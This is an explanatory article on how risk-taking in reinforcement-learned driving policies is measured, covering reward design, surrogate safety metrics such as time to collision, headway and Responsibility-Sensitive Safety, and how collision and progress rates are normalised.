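# Measuring risk-taking in learned driving policies with trajectory metrics

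## What does it mean for a learned driving policy to take risks?

A driving policy is the rule by which an automated car turns what it observes into steering and speed. A learned policy is usually a neural network, and nobody writes down how the car should behave at a junction or behind a slow lorry. Reinforcement learning is a common way to train such a network. The network drives, a formula scores what happens, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that later drives score higher. Training happens mostly in simulators because it involves far more driving and crashing than anyone could safely allow on real roads.

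A learned driving policy takes risks when it accepts a higher chance of a crash, or a worse crash, in exchange for progress. Every useful car takes some risk. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that danger rises as soon as a vehicle starts moving, yet the reward function must encourage movement or the car will never arrive. A policy that crashes because it steers badly is not taking a risk in this sense, even though the crash may look the same.

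### From observation to return

Training proceeds in short time steps, often a tenth of a second each. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, for example, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. At each step, the network receives an observation consisting of the positions and speeds of up to 63 nearby objects, the shape of the road within 100 metres, the car's own speed and the next points on its route. It outputs an action that combines one of seven accelerations with one of thirteen steering angles. The simulator then advances by a tenth of a second, the reward function returns a number for that step, and the cycle repeats for 20 to 40 seconds.

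The recorded sequence of situations and actions over one drive is a trajectory. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write it as τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_T), where each s is a state of the world and each a an action. Adding up the rewards along it gives the return:

G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … + R(s_T−1, a_T−1, s_T)

One drive may go well by luck, so training tries to maximise the expected return, J(π) = E[G(τ)], which is the average of G over all the drives that policy π could produce from its possible starting situations. Averaging the returns of many simulated drives gives an estimate of J(π). Most training algorithms also discount future rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps ahead by γᵏ, with γ slightly below 1, so a reward counts for less the later it comes.

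### What the reward pays for

A driving reward is typically a weighted sum that rises with progress and falls with collisions, uncomfortable acceleration and straying from the lane. The number of terms varies a good deal. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, gave their policies only +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They warn that a policy with such a simple reward may learn to arrive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, since the reward penalizes neither. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used nine terms to train the Gigaflow policy, and Sisask and colleagues follow that design closely. In their version, below, w is the weight on a term and v is the car's speed in metres per second.

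| Term | When it applies | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | On reaching a route point | +0.25 |
| Movement | Each step at 2.5 m/s or faster | up to +0.00025 |
| Collision | On hitting another vehicle | −w(1 + 0.1v), w between 0 and 1 |
| Leaving the road | On hitting the road border | −w(1 + 0.1v), w between 0 and 1 |
| Red light | On crossing the stop line at red | −w, w between 0 and 1 |
| Lane position | Each step, if heading roughly along the lane | highest on a target line near the lane centre; w up to 0.0025 |
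| Heading | Each step | small bonus for driving parallel to the lane, penalty for facing against it; w up to 0.025 |
| Comfort | Each step with acceleration above 3 m/s² | −w, w up to 0.01 |

The weights determine how much progress along the route it takes to offset each penalty. With every weight at its maximum, the setting Sisask and colleagues used for testing, a collision at 10 m/s deducts 2 points, as much as the car earns from eight route points. Route points are about five seconds apart on average, so the collision cancels about 40 seconds of successful driving. The full loss is larger because, at this weight, a collision also ends the drive, and the car misses any points it would have earned afterwards. Hard braking deducts 0.1 points per second.

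Doubling every reward term leaves the ranking of policies unchanged because only the terms' relative sizes matter, so a collision penalty of 1 or 100 can't be interpreted without knowing the reward for progress. Abouelazm and colleagues make a related criticism of the simplest penalties, which subtract a fixed amount for any collision. They object that the number is hard to interpret on its own, and that a scrape at walking pace gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed.

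### Why the policy gambles

A self-driving car on a two-lane road is behind a stopped van. The only way past is through the oncoming lane, where another car is approaching. The driving policy can pull out now or wait until the oncoming lane is clear.

Maximising expected return settles this by averaging the scores of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A crash matters only through the points it loses. If pulling out causes crashes rarely enough, the points gained by arriving sooner outweigh the points lost in crashes, and the policy that pulls out scores better. The standard objective has no separate setting for caution, so it gives the same value to a certain score and a gamble with the same average. Some other training objectives give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

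The reward of Cornelisse and colleagues shows how much this can permit. They discount by 0.99 per tenth of a second. Suppose that pulling out at once brings the car to its destination in 5 seconds, that any crash happens after 2 seconds and ends the drive, and that waiting leads to a safe arrival after 13 seconds. Discounting shrinks the +1 for arriving to about 0.61 if the car goes now and 0.27 if it waits; the −1 for crashing becomes −0.82. With p as the probability of a crash, going now scores better whenever

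0.61(1 − p) − 0.82p > 0.27

which holds for any p below about 23 per cent. Multiply the collision penalty by ten and the threshold falls to roughly 4 per cent. Take away the discount, and let the car wait as long as it likes, and the threshold drops to zero, because a late arrival is then worth as much as an early one. The driving problem is identical in all three cases. Only the arithmetic of the reward has changed, and with it the risk that the best policy takes. (When the alternative is to stay parked rather than to wait, the break-even probability is called the indifference point.)

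Trained policies show the hurry that discounting creates. Cornelisse and colleagues found that their plain policies finished a drive in 38 steps on average, against 64 for policies trained with an extra term that kept them close to human driving. They describe human drivers as trying to arrive on time, not as early as possible. To counter the same pressure, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights in training to ten seconds, so that a policy with a substantial red-light penalty would never gain by running one, and switched off their small penalty for elapsed time whenever the car was stopped.

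Without such precautions, a reward function can favor crashing over waiting. Abouelazm and colleagues, drawing on Knox and colleagues, describe a car blocked by a stationary obstacle. If the reward penalizes every moment of delay, a long enough wait brings a larger total penalty than a collision, so driving into the obstacle scores higher.

### The other cars

What happens after the car pulls out depends on the approaching driver, and therefore on how the simulator moves that driver. The relevant tests run in closed loop, meaning that each action the car takes changes the situation it observes next. An open-loop test only compares the policy's output with what a human did at the same moment in a recording, so a small error cannot grow into a crash. Researchers usually supply the traffic in a closed loop in one of three ways.

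The Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, is a formula for following the vehicle ahead:

dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed it would settle at on an empty road, s the gap to whatever is in front, s* the gap it needs for safety, a its maximum acceleration, and δ an exponent, usually 4. As the gap shrinks towards s*, the last term grows and the car brakes. The formula sets only the car's speed, and the car steers along a fixed path, either the centre of the lane or the route a human once took. An approaching IDM car may therefore brake for the car passing the van, but it will not move towards the kerb to make room.

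In log replay, the other vehicles repeat recorded human trajectories and don't react to the tested car. If the recorded driver had an empty lane ahead, the replayed car keeps driving even when the tested car is in that lane. Cornelisse and colleagues note that replayed cars sometimes hit the tested car from behind, which no policy could be expected to prevent every time.

In self-play, copies of the same policy drive all the cars. They drive almost at random early in training and improve together. The approaching car at the van therefore has the same habits as the car pulling out, and over billions of steps the two can develop conventions that work between them but that no human driver shares.

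These choices affect what a crash count means. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 collisions of their policy in 44,097 simulated scenes with IDM traffic. They attributed 55.6 per cent to unavoidable behaviour by the IDM cars, such as swerving straight into the tested car, and 41.7 per cent to scenes that began with vehicles or pedestrians already in contact. They judged the remaining five collisions to be avoidable and the policy's fault.

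Four names recur in this literature:

- CARLA is a simulator with realistic graphics and invented towns, whose benchmark routes of one to three kilometres include hand-designed hazards.
- nuPlan is a benchmark built on 1,282 hours of recorded driving in four cities.
- The Waymo Open Motion Dataset holds more than 570 hours of recorded traffic from six US cities, which simulators such as Waymax and PufferDrive use as starting situations.
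- PufferDrive is a simulator that leaves out camera images and treats road users as moving boxes, which makes it fast enough to train policies by self-play on a single graphics card.

### One collision, three causes

Suppose the car pulls out past the van and hits the oncoming vehicle. The trajectory records the positions, speeds and moment of contact. At least three different histories could have produced this trajectory.

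A policy may crash because its reward made the risk worthwhile. In that case the learning has not failed, because the policy's behaviour fits the true odds and crashes happen about as often as would be expected given the reward weights. Such a policy can be quite skilful. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and found that in about 16 per cent of them the car had swung into the oncoming lane to get round the stop line. The penalty applied only to crossing the line, which spanned only the car's own side of the road, so more training would be unlikely to stop this behaviour.

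Or the network may not have learned the better behaviour, even though waiting, or pulling out and tucking back in behind the van, would have earned more under the same reward. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their policy at several stages of training on a road where an obstruction forces several lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After 100 billion, all of them merged reliably. We can infer little about the collision penalty from the early crashes, since the same training scheme later produced cars that hardly crashed.

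The remaining possibility is that the policy misjudged the other driver, meaning that its responses suit the drivers it trained with and this driver behaves differently. The network need not contain an explicit forecast. A policy trained by self-play may pull out into a gap that is safe only if the oncoming car slows down, as its copies always did. Sisask and colleagues saw nearly this behaviour in CARLA. Their policy would start to pass a vehicle while another came towards it, both would brake, and then neither would move. Their better policy had 15 collisions with vehicles on the CARLA routes, three of them in the oncoming lane during a pass, and they list relying too much on other drivers' cooperation among its failings. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) measured this effect. With the same reward and network in both tests, policies trained by self-play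 had almost no at-fault collisions among copies of themselves, and a rate at least ten times higher among IDM cars.

Someone with the reward function and the simulator can begin to tell these explanations apart. They can run the scene at the van many times, in all the versions that look alike to the policy, and compare the average return from pulling out with the average from waiting. If pulling out scores higher in the traffic where the crash occurred, the risk is worth taking under the reward function. If it scores higher only among the drivers the policy trained with, the policy learned behaviour that suits its training traffic but not the traffic where it crashed. If waiting scores higher in both, training did not optimise the policy well enough. Few publications provide enough information for this comparison. Of the eight papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely and found to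 reward driving habits as well as outcomes, only three reported returns, so it was unclear how far frequent collisions came from poor optimisation and how far from the reward itself. Someone who has only the trajectories has to start from where the car was and how close it came to everything else.

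## How do lane position and distance to others show how much risk a car is taking?

The positions, speeds and headings in a trajectory are enough to calculate how closely the tested car kept to its lane and how near it came to other road users. The calculations are mostly simple, but a high or low value can mean several things. Researchers devised many of the measures to study human drivers in particular situations, such as one car following another. Most measures of closeness also depend on a guess about what the other road user would have done next.

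### Position in the lane

Lateral offset, d, is the sideways distance between the centre of the car and the centre line of its lane. Most publications average its size over all T time steps of a drive:

mean offset = (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |d_T|) / T

Distelzweig and colleagues turn a car's mean offset from the centre line into a score that falls from 1 at zero offset to 0 at 2 metres. The same offset matters more in a narrow lane than in a wide one, so Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, divide the offset by the width of the lane. The lane's edges then always lie at −½ and +½, and a car that follows one edge of a widening lane doesn't count as moving sideways.

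Heading error, ψ, is the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the lane. A car travelling at speed v drifts across the lane at v sin ψ. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), an error of 2 degrees means a drift of about half a metre per second. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so at that rate it would reach the line in 1.6 seconds. Distelzweig and colleagues report the share of time steps with a heading error below 15 degrees. This tolerance is generous at speed, because a car just inside it at 15 m/s moves sideways at almost 4 m/s and can cross a whole lane in under a second.

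The room left on one side of the car is

g = b − d − w/2

where w is the width of the car, b is the distance from the lane's centre line to the edge in question, and d counts as positive towards that edge. With the lane marking as the edge, g reaches zero when the car touches the line. With the kerb or verge as the edge, g is the distance to the edge of the road. (The formula assumes that the car is parallel to the lane. At an angle, its corners reach further out.) Distelzweig and colleagues record that a car has left the road if it crosses the road edge at any time step, so briefly clipping a verge counts the same as driving into a field.

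Lane invasions per kilometre are the number of times a wheel crosses a lane marking, divided by the distance driven. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) reported this figure alongside mean offset and collisions for policies that followed a winding road in CARLA. There was no other traffic, so the cars could only hit scenery. One policy's reward penalised offset, heading error and lane invasions. Another policy was rewarded only for reaching its goal without a collision, and learned partly from failed drives by treating places the car reached as if they had been the goal.

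| | Lane-keeping reward | Goal-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training routes: mean offset | 0.08 m | 0.39 m |
| Training routes: lane invasions per km | 25.6 | 158.9 |
| Training routes: collisions per km | 2.61 | 0.48 |
| New routes: mean offset | 0.82 m | 0.71 m |
| New routes: lane invasions per km | 68.8 | 168.4 |
| New routes: collisions per km | 10.0 | 16.9 |

On the training routes, the policy with far worse lane-keeping had fewer collisions. That result is shaky because each figure averages three training runs, and the 2.61 has a standard deviation of 3.69. The lane measures disagreed on the new routes, where the goal-only policy stayed closer to the centre on average but crossed the markings more than twice as often. A car that weaves back and forth over a line can produce this combination, whereas one that leaves its lane once and stays out has a large mean offset but few crossings.

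The mean absolute offset also doesn't distinguish a car that holds a steady position from one that weaves. A car that stays 0.4 metres left of centre has about the same mean absolute offset as one that spends half its time 0.4 metres to the left and half 0.4 metres to the right. The standard deviation of the signed offset is zero for the first car and about 0.4 metres for the second.

A large offset from the lane centre may be a mistake or a precaution. Suppose a cyclist's outer elbow is 1 metre from the kerb of a 3.5-metre lane. A car 1.8 metres wide that stays in the middle of the lane will hit the cyclist, since its near side is 0.85 metres from the kerb. If the car moves 1.2 metres away from the kerb, it leaves a gap of just over a metre but puts its far wheels about a third of a metre over the line. The careful driver therefore has a larger offset and one more lane invasion than the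 driver who hits the cyclist.

Wang, Fernandez Lopez and Stiller, in *Realistic Single-Shot and Long-Term Collision Risk for a Human-Style Safer Driving*, treat moving aside for a fast oncoming vehicle as human-like behaviour that a good risk measure should produce. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, give more weight to sideways clearance when a car meets oncoming traffic or passes a stationary obstacle, and to lengthwise clearance when it follows another car. An analyst can separate drifting from giving room by splitting the trajectory according to what was nearby. On an empty road, lane offset mostly reflects how steadily the policy steers, but beside a cyclist it has to be read together with the gap to the cyclist.

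### Following another car

The plainest measure of closeness is the minimum distance, the smallest gap between the tested car and any object i at any time t of the drive:

d_min = min over t and i of D(car, object i, t)

D is the gap between the two outlines. Thaler, Rammerstorfer and colleagues used a version of this measure to test a robot vehicle that followed a path around obstacles (*Reinforcement learning for safety-critical control of an automated vehicle*, 2023). They also measured the share of time steps that the robot spent within about 2 metres of an obstacle.

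Distance to other cars is hard to interpret as a measure of risk without speed. In *Learning Risk Level Set Parameters from Data Sets for Safer Driving*, Pierson, Schwarting and colleagues scored the risk to human drivers in recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways. The mean distance to the nearest car travelling the same way was 17.7 metres at low-risk moments and 7.4 metres at high-risk ones. Mean speed also fell, from 28 to 20 m/s, partly because the high-risk group included a lot of stop-and-go traffic. The risk score rises as other cars get nearer, so these results don't confirm that short distances lead to crashes.

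Three common measures bring in speed. For a follower at speed v₁, a leader at speed v₂ and a bumper-to-bumper gap s, they are:

headway = s / v₁

TTC = s / (v₁ − v₂) if v₁ > v₂, otherwise infinite

required deceleration = (v₁ − v₂)² / 2s if v₁ > v₂, otherwise zero

Headway is the time the following car needs to reach the leading car's current position. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021) note in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* that authorities in several countries use headway in their advice to drivers and as a threshold for fines. Time to collision, or TTC, is the time until contact if both cars keep their speeds. Required deceleration is the steady braking the following car would need to just avoid contact if the leading car kept its speed.

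Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, make a more pessimistic assumption in their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They suppose that the leader suddenly brakes hard, and that the follower speeds up throughout its reaction time and then brakes only moderately. The minimum safe distance is the gap that just prevents a crash in that case:

d_RSS = max{0, v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/2b₁ − v₂²/2b₂}

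The follower accelerates at no more than a during its reaction time ρ, then brakes at b₁ or harder. The leader brakes at no more than b₂. The first two terms are the distance the follower covers while reacting, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance.

Take a car at 15 m/s that is 20 metres behind one at 10 m/s. Headway is 20/15 = 1.33 seconds, TTC is 20/5 = 4 seconds, and the required deceleration is 25/40 = 0.625 m/s², a light touch on the brakes. For RSS, let the reaction time be 1 second, the acceleration 2 m/s², the follower's braking 4 m/s² and the leader's 8 m/s². The minimum distance is then

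15 + 1 + 289/8 − 100/16 ≈ 46 metres

which is more than twice the actual gap. The measures disagree because of what they assume about the leader. If it carries on at 10 m/s, gentle braking is enough. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops within 6.25 metres, which leaves the follower about 26 metres. A follower that takes a second to react needs 29 metres even if it then brakes just as hard.

Now put both cars at 15 m/s with a gap of 2 metres.

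| | 15 m/s behind 10 m/s, gap 20 m | Both at 15 m/s, gap 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Headway | 1.33 s | 0.13 s |
| TTC | 4 s | infinite |
| Required deceleration | 0.625 m/s² | 0 |
| RSS minimum distance | 46 m | 38 m |

In the second situation, if the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the cars collide 0.7 seconds later, before a follower with a one-second reaction time has begun to slow down. TTC and required deceleration show no risk here. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) lists this as one of two major shortcomings of conventional TTC, which dates from Hayward's work in 1972. A policy that tailgates at a matched speed can therefore have an excellent TTC record, and the analyst needs headway or an RSS distance to detect the tailgating.

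Whether a gap counts as safe under RSS depends heavily on the settings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that an automated car usually reacts faster than a person and can brake more effectively. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 8 m/s², the minimum distance in the first example drops from 46 metres to about 12, and the 20-metre gap becomes acceptable. By contrast, setting no limit on the leader's braking means treating every car ahead as stationary, which they say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to choose the values. Until that happens, a count of RSS violations means little unless the settings are reported with it.

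A car can also be too close to another without breaking the RSS rules, since the other driver may have cut in. The rules require a proper response, which in this case means braking by at least b₁ from the end of the reaction time until the distance is safe again. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, warns that such responses can be quite harsh on comfort and fuel consumption. To determine whether the policy chose the risk, an analyst should look at how the gap became short and what the car did next.

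None of these measures gives the severity of the crash that might follow. A TTC of 1 second could mean a closing speed of 2 m/s over 2 metres or 20 m/s over 20 metres. *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (2023) therefore pairs the time to a collision with Delta-V, the change in a vehicle's speed during the impact, which depends on both vehicles' masses and their speeds before it. If two cars of equal mass stay together after contact, each changes speed by half the closing speed, so the first example would have a Delta-V of 1 m/s if neither car braked.

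### Crossing and oncoming traffic

The other shortcoming that *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* lists is that conventional TTC assumes both vehicles are in the same lane. In two dimensions, TTC is the earliest time at which the vehicles would touch if both kept their present speed and direction:

TTC = the smallest t ≥ 0 for which D(p₁ + v₁t, p₂ + v₂t) = 0

Here p is a vehicle's position, v is its velocity vector, and D is the gap between the vehicles. If the vehicles never touch, the time to collision (TTC) is infinite.

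TTC can change greatly depending on whether the software treats each car as a point or a rectangle. Suppose two cars approach a crossroads at right angles, both at 10 m/s, with their centres 30 and 34 metres from the crossing point. If each car is a single point, the first passes 0.4 seconds before the second and TTC is infinite. If each is a rectangle 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, TTC is 3.1 seconds because the second car hits the first. Westhofen and colleagues warn that TTC calculated with single points is infinite in many intersection scenes, and they advise against relying on it alone there.

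One alternative is to calculate how close the two vehicles will get even if they miss. For two points, let r be the position of one relative to the other and u its relative velocity. The closest encounter comes at

t* = −(r · u) / |u|²

and the distance at that moment is |r + u t*|. For the cars at the crossroads this gives 2.8 metres after 3.2 seconds, which is too close for two vehicles of that size.

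Post-encroachment time, or PET, looks back at what happened and needs no forecast. It applies to an area that both road users pass through, such as the middle of a junction:

PET = (time when the second road user enters the area) − (time when the first one leaves it)

For the car passing a stopped van, the area is the stretch of oncoming lane beside the van. If the car is back in its own lane 6 seconds after pulling out and the oncoming vehicle arrives at 7.2 seconds, PET is 1.2 seconds. PET may be that large only because the oncoming driver braked. A policy that relies on others to slow down may therefore have acceptable PETs, so the other vehicle's deceleration should be reported with PET.

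RSS also covers cars that meet head-on. The minimum distance is the sum of what both cars need to react and stop. With both at 10 m/s and the follower's settings from the earlier example, each needs 29 metres, so the car passing the van should have at least 58 metres between itself and the oncoming vehicle. (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the car on the wrong side of the road to brake harder than the other, which would shorten this.)

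The forecasts above include only one future for each vehicle. Wang and colleagues instead simulated thousands of small random changes in steering and acceleration over the next 0.2 seconds and recorded how often the two vehicles collided. They fitted a formula to the results so a car could calculate the risk while driving. Their measure can be high for two cars travelling fast and close together at equal speeds, even though TTC is infinite. However, the result depends on the size of the random changes, which Wang and colleagues had to choose.

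### Summarising a whole drive

These measures produce a value at every time step, except for PET, which has one value per encounter. A published table usually has one number per drive or per policy, and the method used to aggregate the values can reverse a comparison.

Consider two 60-second drives. In drive A, TTC drops to 1 second for half a second, perhaps because someone cuts in. In drive B, the car closes slowly on one vehicle after another, spending 20 seconds in total at a TTC of 2.5 seconds. The rest of the time, neither car is closing on anything.

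| | Drive A | Drive B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum TTC | 1 s | 2.5 s |
| 5th percentile of TTC | infinite | 2.5 s |
| Time with TTC below 3 s | 0.5 s | 20 s |
| Total shortfall below 3 s | 1 s² | 10 s² |

Drive A is the riskier one by its minimum and the safer one by everything else. The last two rows are known as time exposed TTC and time integrated TTC. With a threshold τ and time steps of length Δt, they are

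TET = Δt × (number of steps with TTC ≤ τ)

TIT = Δt × (sum of τ − TTC over those steps)

TIT gives extra weight to the moments when TTC is far below the threshold, so Westhofen and colleagues consider it the more accurate of the two. Mean TTC isn't useful here because it is infinite for both drives. An analyst who wants an average can instead average 1/TTC, which is zero whenever the cars aren't getting closer.

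Because the minimum can only fall as a drive goes on, a policy tested on longer routes looks more dangerous. Dividing TET by the length of the drive avoids this problem. In recorded data, a single tracking error can also produce the minimum. Westhofen and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say which way of summarising is best in general, and they call for experiments that compare them.

Time below a threshold and the lower percentiles are more useful for judging risk-taking than the value at a single bad moment, which another driver may have caused. A car that spends a third of its time at a short headway has had many chances to drop back, so the short headway is more likely to come from the learned policy.

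The threshold is a convention. Distelzweig and colleagues use 3 seconds of TTC when they search recorded human driving for difficult scenes. With a threshold of 2 seconds in the example above, drive B's exposure would fall from 20 seconds to zero and drive A's would stay the same. Arun, Haque and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Traffic Conflict-Based Safety Measures*, found that thresholds in the literature vary with the traffic environment and the application. Definitions of a near-crash also vary. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* lists one based on braking of 1.5 m/s² together with a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², and another that includes any headway under 0.6 seconds, so the same driving can yield very different numbers of near-crashes.

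### Do near-misses predict crashes?

Surrogate safety measures, such as TTC and headway, are used in place of crash counts when crashes are rare. They are useful for this only if they correlate with the crash rate.

Much of the evidence about human drivers comes from the 100-Car study, which recorded ordinary driving around Washington, DC, for a year. *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* reports that the recordings cover 2 million miles and 43,000 hours. It extracted 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes from the recordings, where a near-crash was an event in which the driver avoided a crash by a quick evasive manoeuvre.

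In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) used these data to test whether near-crashes could be pooled with crashes when estimating how dangerous a behaviour is. They found that how often a contributing factor appeared in near-crashes was strongly related to how often it appeared in crashes. According to slides on the research from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, a regression also linked more near-crashes with more crashes (coefficient 0.21, p < 0.0001). Pooling made the estimates more precise but consistently understated how much a behaviour raised the risk of a crash. Guo and colleagues concluded that near-crashes are worth using when a study is too small to produce enough crashes.

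The VTTI slides also show that the ratio of crashes to near-crashes differed significantly with traffic density (p < 0.001), road curvature and road surface condition (both p = 0.02), but not with the driver's age or sex, the lighting or the weather. So if one policy drives in dense traffic and another on open roads, their near-miss rates don't show which will crash more.

The ratio of near-crashes to crashes also depends on how each is defined. The 100-Car data contain about 11 near-crashes for every crash. In SHRP 2, a larger American study of the same type, *Crashing Left vs. Right* counts 1,465 crashes and 2,272 near-crashes, or about 1.6 to one. Part of the difference is probably because SHRP 2 classed any contact with an object, or even a single tyre leaving the road, as a crash. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* grades near-crashes by severity and supports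 using those of high and moderate severity to study crash risk.

A count of near-misses still isn't a crash probability. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for estimating events rarer than any in the data, offers a way to get from one to the other. In the version that *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses, the analyst collects the encounters in which TTC fell below a threshold τ and reverses the sign of each value, so that larger numbers mean more danger. The next step is to fit a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to how far the values go beyond the threshold. A crash corresponds to a TTC of zero, so the curve gives the chance that an encounter goes all the way:

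P(crash, given a near-miss) = (1 + ξτ/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale of the curve and ξ the shape of its tail. If the bracket is zero or negative while ξ is negative, the probability is zero. Multiplying by the number of near-misses in a period gives the expected number of crashes.

If τ is 2 seconds, σ is 0.5 and ξ is −0.2, the probability is 0.2⁵, or about one crash in 3,100 near-misses. With ξ at −0.1 it is about one in 165, and with ξ at −0.25 crashes are impossible. ξ has to be estimated from the near-misses, which may all lie well short of a crash, so a small error in the fit can change the estimated probability twentyfold.

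Studies that check such estimates against real crash records are fairly encouraging. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* cites earlier work in which the method predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression models did. *A cross-comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques* (2024) found that the accuracy of models using a single measure depended on which measure they used. A model that combined two measures, with a threshold that adapted to conditions, predicted crashes better than the corresponding model based on the worst value in each block of time. Researchers have begun to apply the method to data from automated vehicles. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work by Anis and colleagues, who calculated two-dimensional TTC from the vehicles' sensor data and estimated crash risk on six networks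 of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Arun and colleagues nevertheless called for more modelling of the link between conflicts and crashes to validate these measures.

A more basic objection is that there is no reason to expect the human ratio of near-misses to crashes to hold for a neural network. *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) reports that some researchers regard near-misses and crashes as separate kinds of event, while others hold that a near-miss becomes a crash when nobody takes evasive action. Even on the second view, the lack of evasive action needs explaining. For human drivers the explanation is often distraction, which the same paper links to 30 per cent of police-reported crashes in the United States. A neural network fails for other reasons, such as meeting a situation unlike any in its training.

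*From Lagging to Leading* (2026), which tests hard braking as an early sign of dangerous road sections, summarises a view in the literature that a surrogate for crashes is valid if it leads to the same conclusions as crashes would. By that standard, near-misses may be good enough to rank two versions of a policy in the same traffic but still be useless for predicting how often either will crash. In a simulator, researchers can test the ranking by running both versions until they have crashed often enough to compare.

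Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that the relation between "almost an accident" and an accident is likely to break down in difficult, rare cases, where it matters most. They were writing about moments when a safety driver has to take over from an automated car. A policy may keep generous gaps for hours, then swerve at an object it has never encountered and crash. There would be no run of near-misses before that crash, so it would appear only in the collision count.

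## How are collisions and progress counted, and how much driving does a reliable figure need?

A collision rate is the number of crashes divided by the amount of driving. Researchers measure that amount in drives, kilometres or time, and changing the unit can move a policy from safest to most dangerous in a table's ranking.

Two cars that scrape along each other for a second overlap in ten consecutive time steps, and software that counted steps would record ten collisions. Under nuPlan's definitions, as *LLM-Assist* (2024) describes them, a contact counts as one event however long it lasts, and the software ignores the other party for the rest of the drive. Software can also miss a glancing contact that begins and ends between two steps. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested driving networks in reconstructed street scenes that advance by a quarter of a second at a time, so they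 check the whole area that each car sweeps as it moves.

### Per drive, per kilometre or per hour

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, trained policies with twelve different reward functions in CARLA, three times each, among cars, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians. Their own method, DriveVLM-RL, takes part of its reward from AI models that judge images of the scene for danger. These are the training figures for five of the twelve:

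| | Mean speed | Distance per drive | Drives with a collision | Collisions per km | Collisions per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIRL-SAC | 15.2 km/h | 14 m | 8.3% | 130.8 | 3.03 |
| Chen-SAC | 25.1 km/h | 561 m | 29.3% | 2.71 | 1.83 |
| Revolve-auto | 17.9 km/h | 1,284 m | 93.0% | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| VLM-SR | 1.5 km/h | 53 m | 2.4% | 42.7 | 0.19 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 23.1 km/h | 1,347 m | 19.0% | 1.61 | 0.36 |

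Revolve-auto has the highest collision rate per drive of the twelve policies, but the lowest per kilometre. It covers more than a kilometre in a typical drive, so it has far more chances to crash than a policy that stops after 50 metres.

TIRL-SAC's reward is −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. Chen-SAC, which is also rewarded for speed, has three and a half times as many collisions per drive, but TIRL-SAC has 48 times as many per kilometre. Huang and colleagues conclude that TIRL-SAC learned to avoid crashes by hardly moving, since it gets no reward for making progress. On test routes it averaged 0.45 km/h, covered 1.5 metres per drive and never reached a destination.

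Counting by time favours slow cars, because

collisions per hour = collisions per km × speed in km/h

A car that crashes twice per kilometre at 5 km/h has 10 collisions an hour, while one that crashes once per kilometre at 20 km/h has 20. Counting collisions by time can therefore make a slower car look safer even when it crashes more often per kilometre, which is largely why VLM-SR has the fewest collisions per time step of the twelve policies.

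Collisions per kilometre is usually the fairest of these figures when drives differ in length, and the easiest to compare with statistics on human drivers. It still depends on the road, since collisions are less likely on a kilometre of empty motorway than on one of town streets. When every policy drives the same short scenarios, the share of drives with a collision works well enough.

How researchers average the figures also matters. TIRL-SAC's 0.083 collisions over 14 metres would come to about 6 per kilometre, far below the published 131. The published figure may be an average of the collision rates of individual drives, in which case a crash after 2 metres counts as 500 collisions per kilometre. Dividing total collisions by total distance avoids this problem.

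### Progress

A parked car has a perfect collision record, so a safety figure means little without a measure of progress beside it. Three are common:

- Route completion is the distance covered along the planned route, divided by the length of the route. (Huang and colleagues use the same name for the number of routes a car finishes in one drive.)
- Goal reached is the share of drives in which the car arrives. In BehaviorBench, the benchmark that Distelzweig and colleagues built from Waymo recordings, the car has to come within 2 metres of its goal at low speed.
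- Mean speed is distance divided by time.

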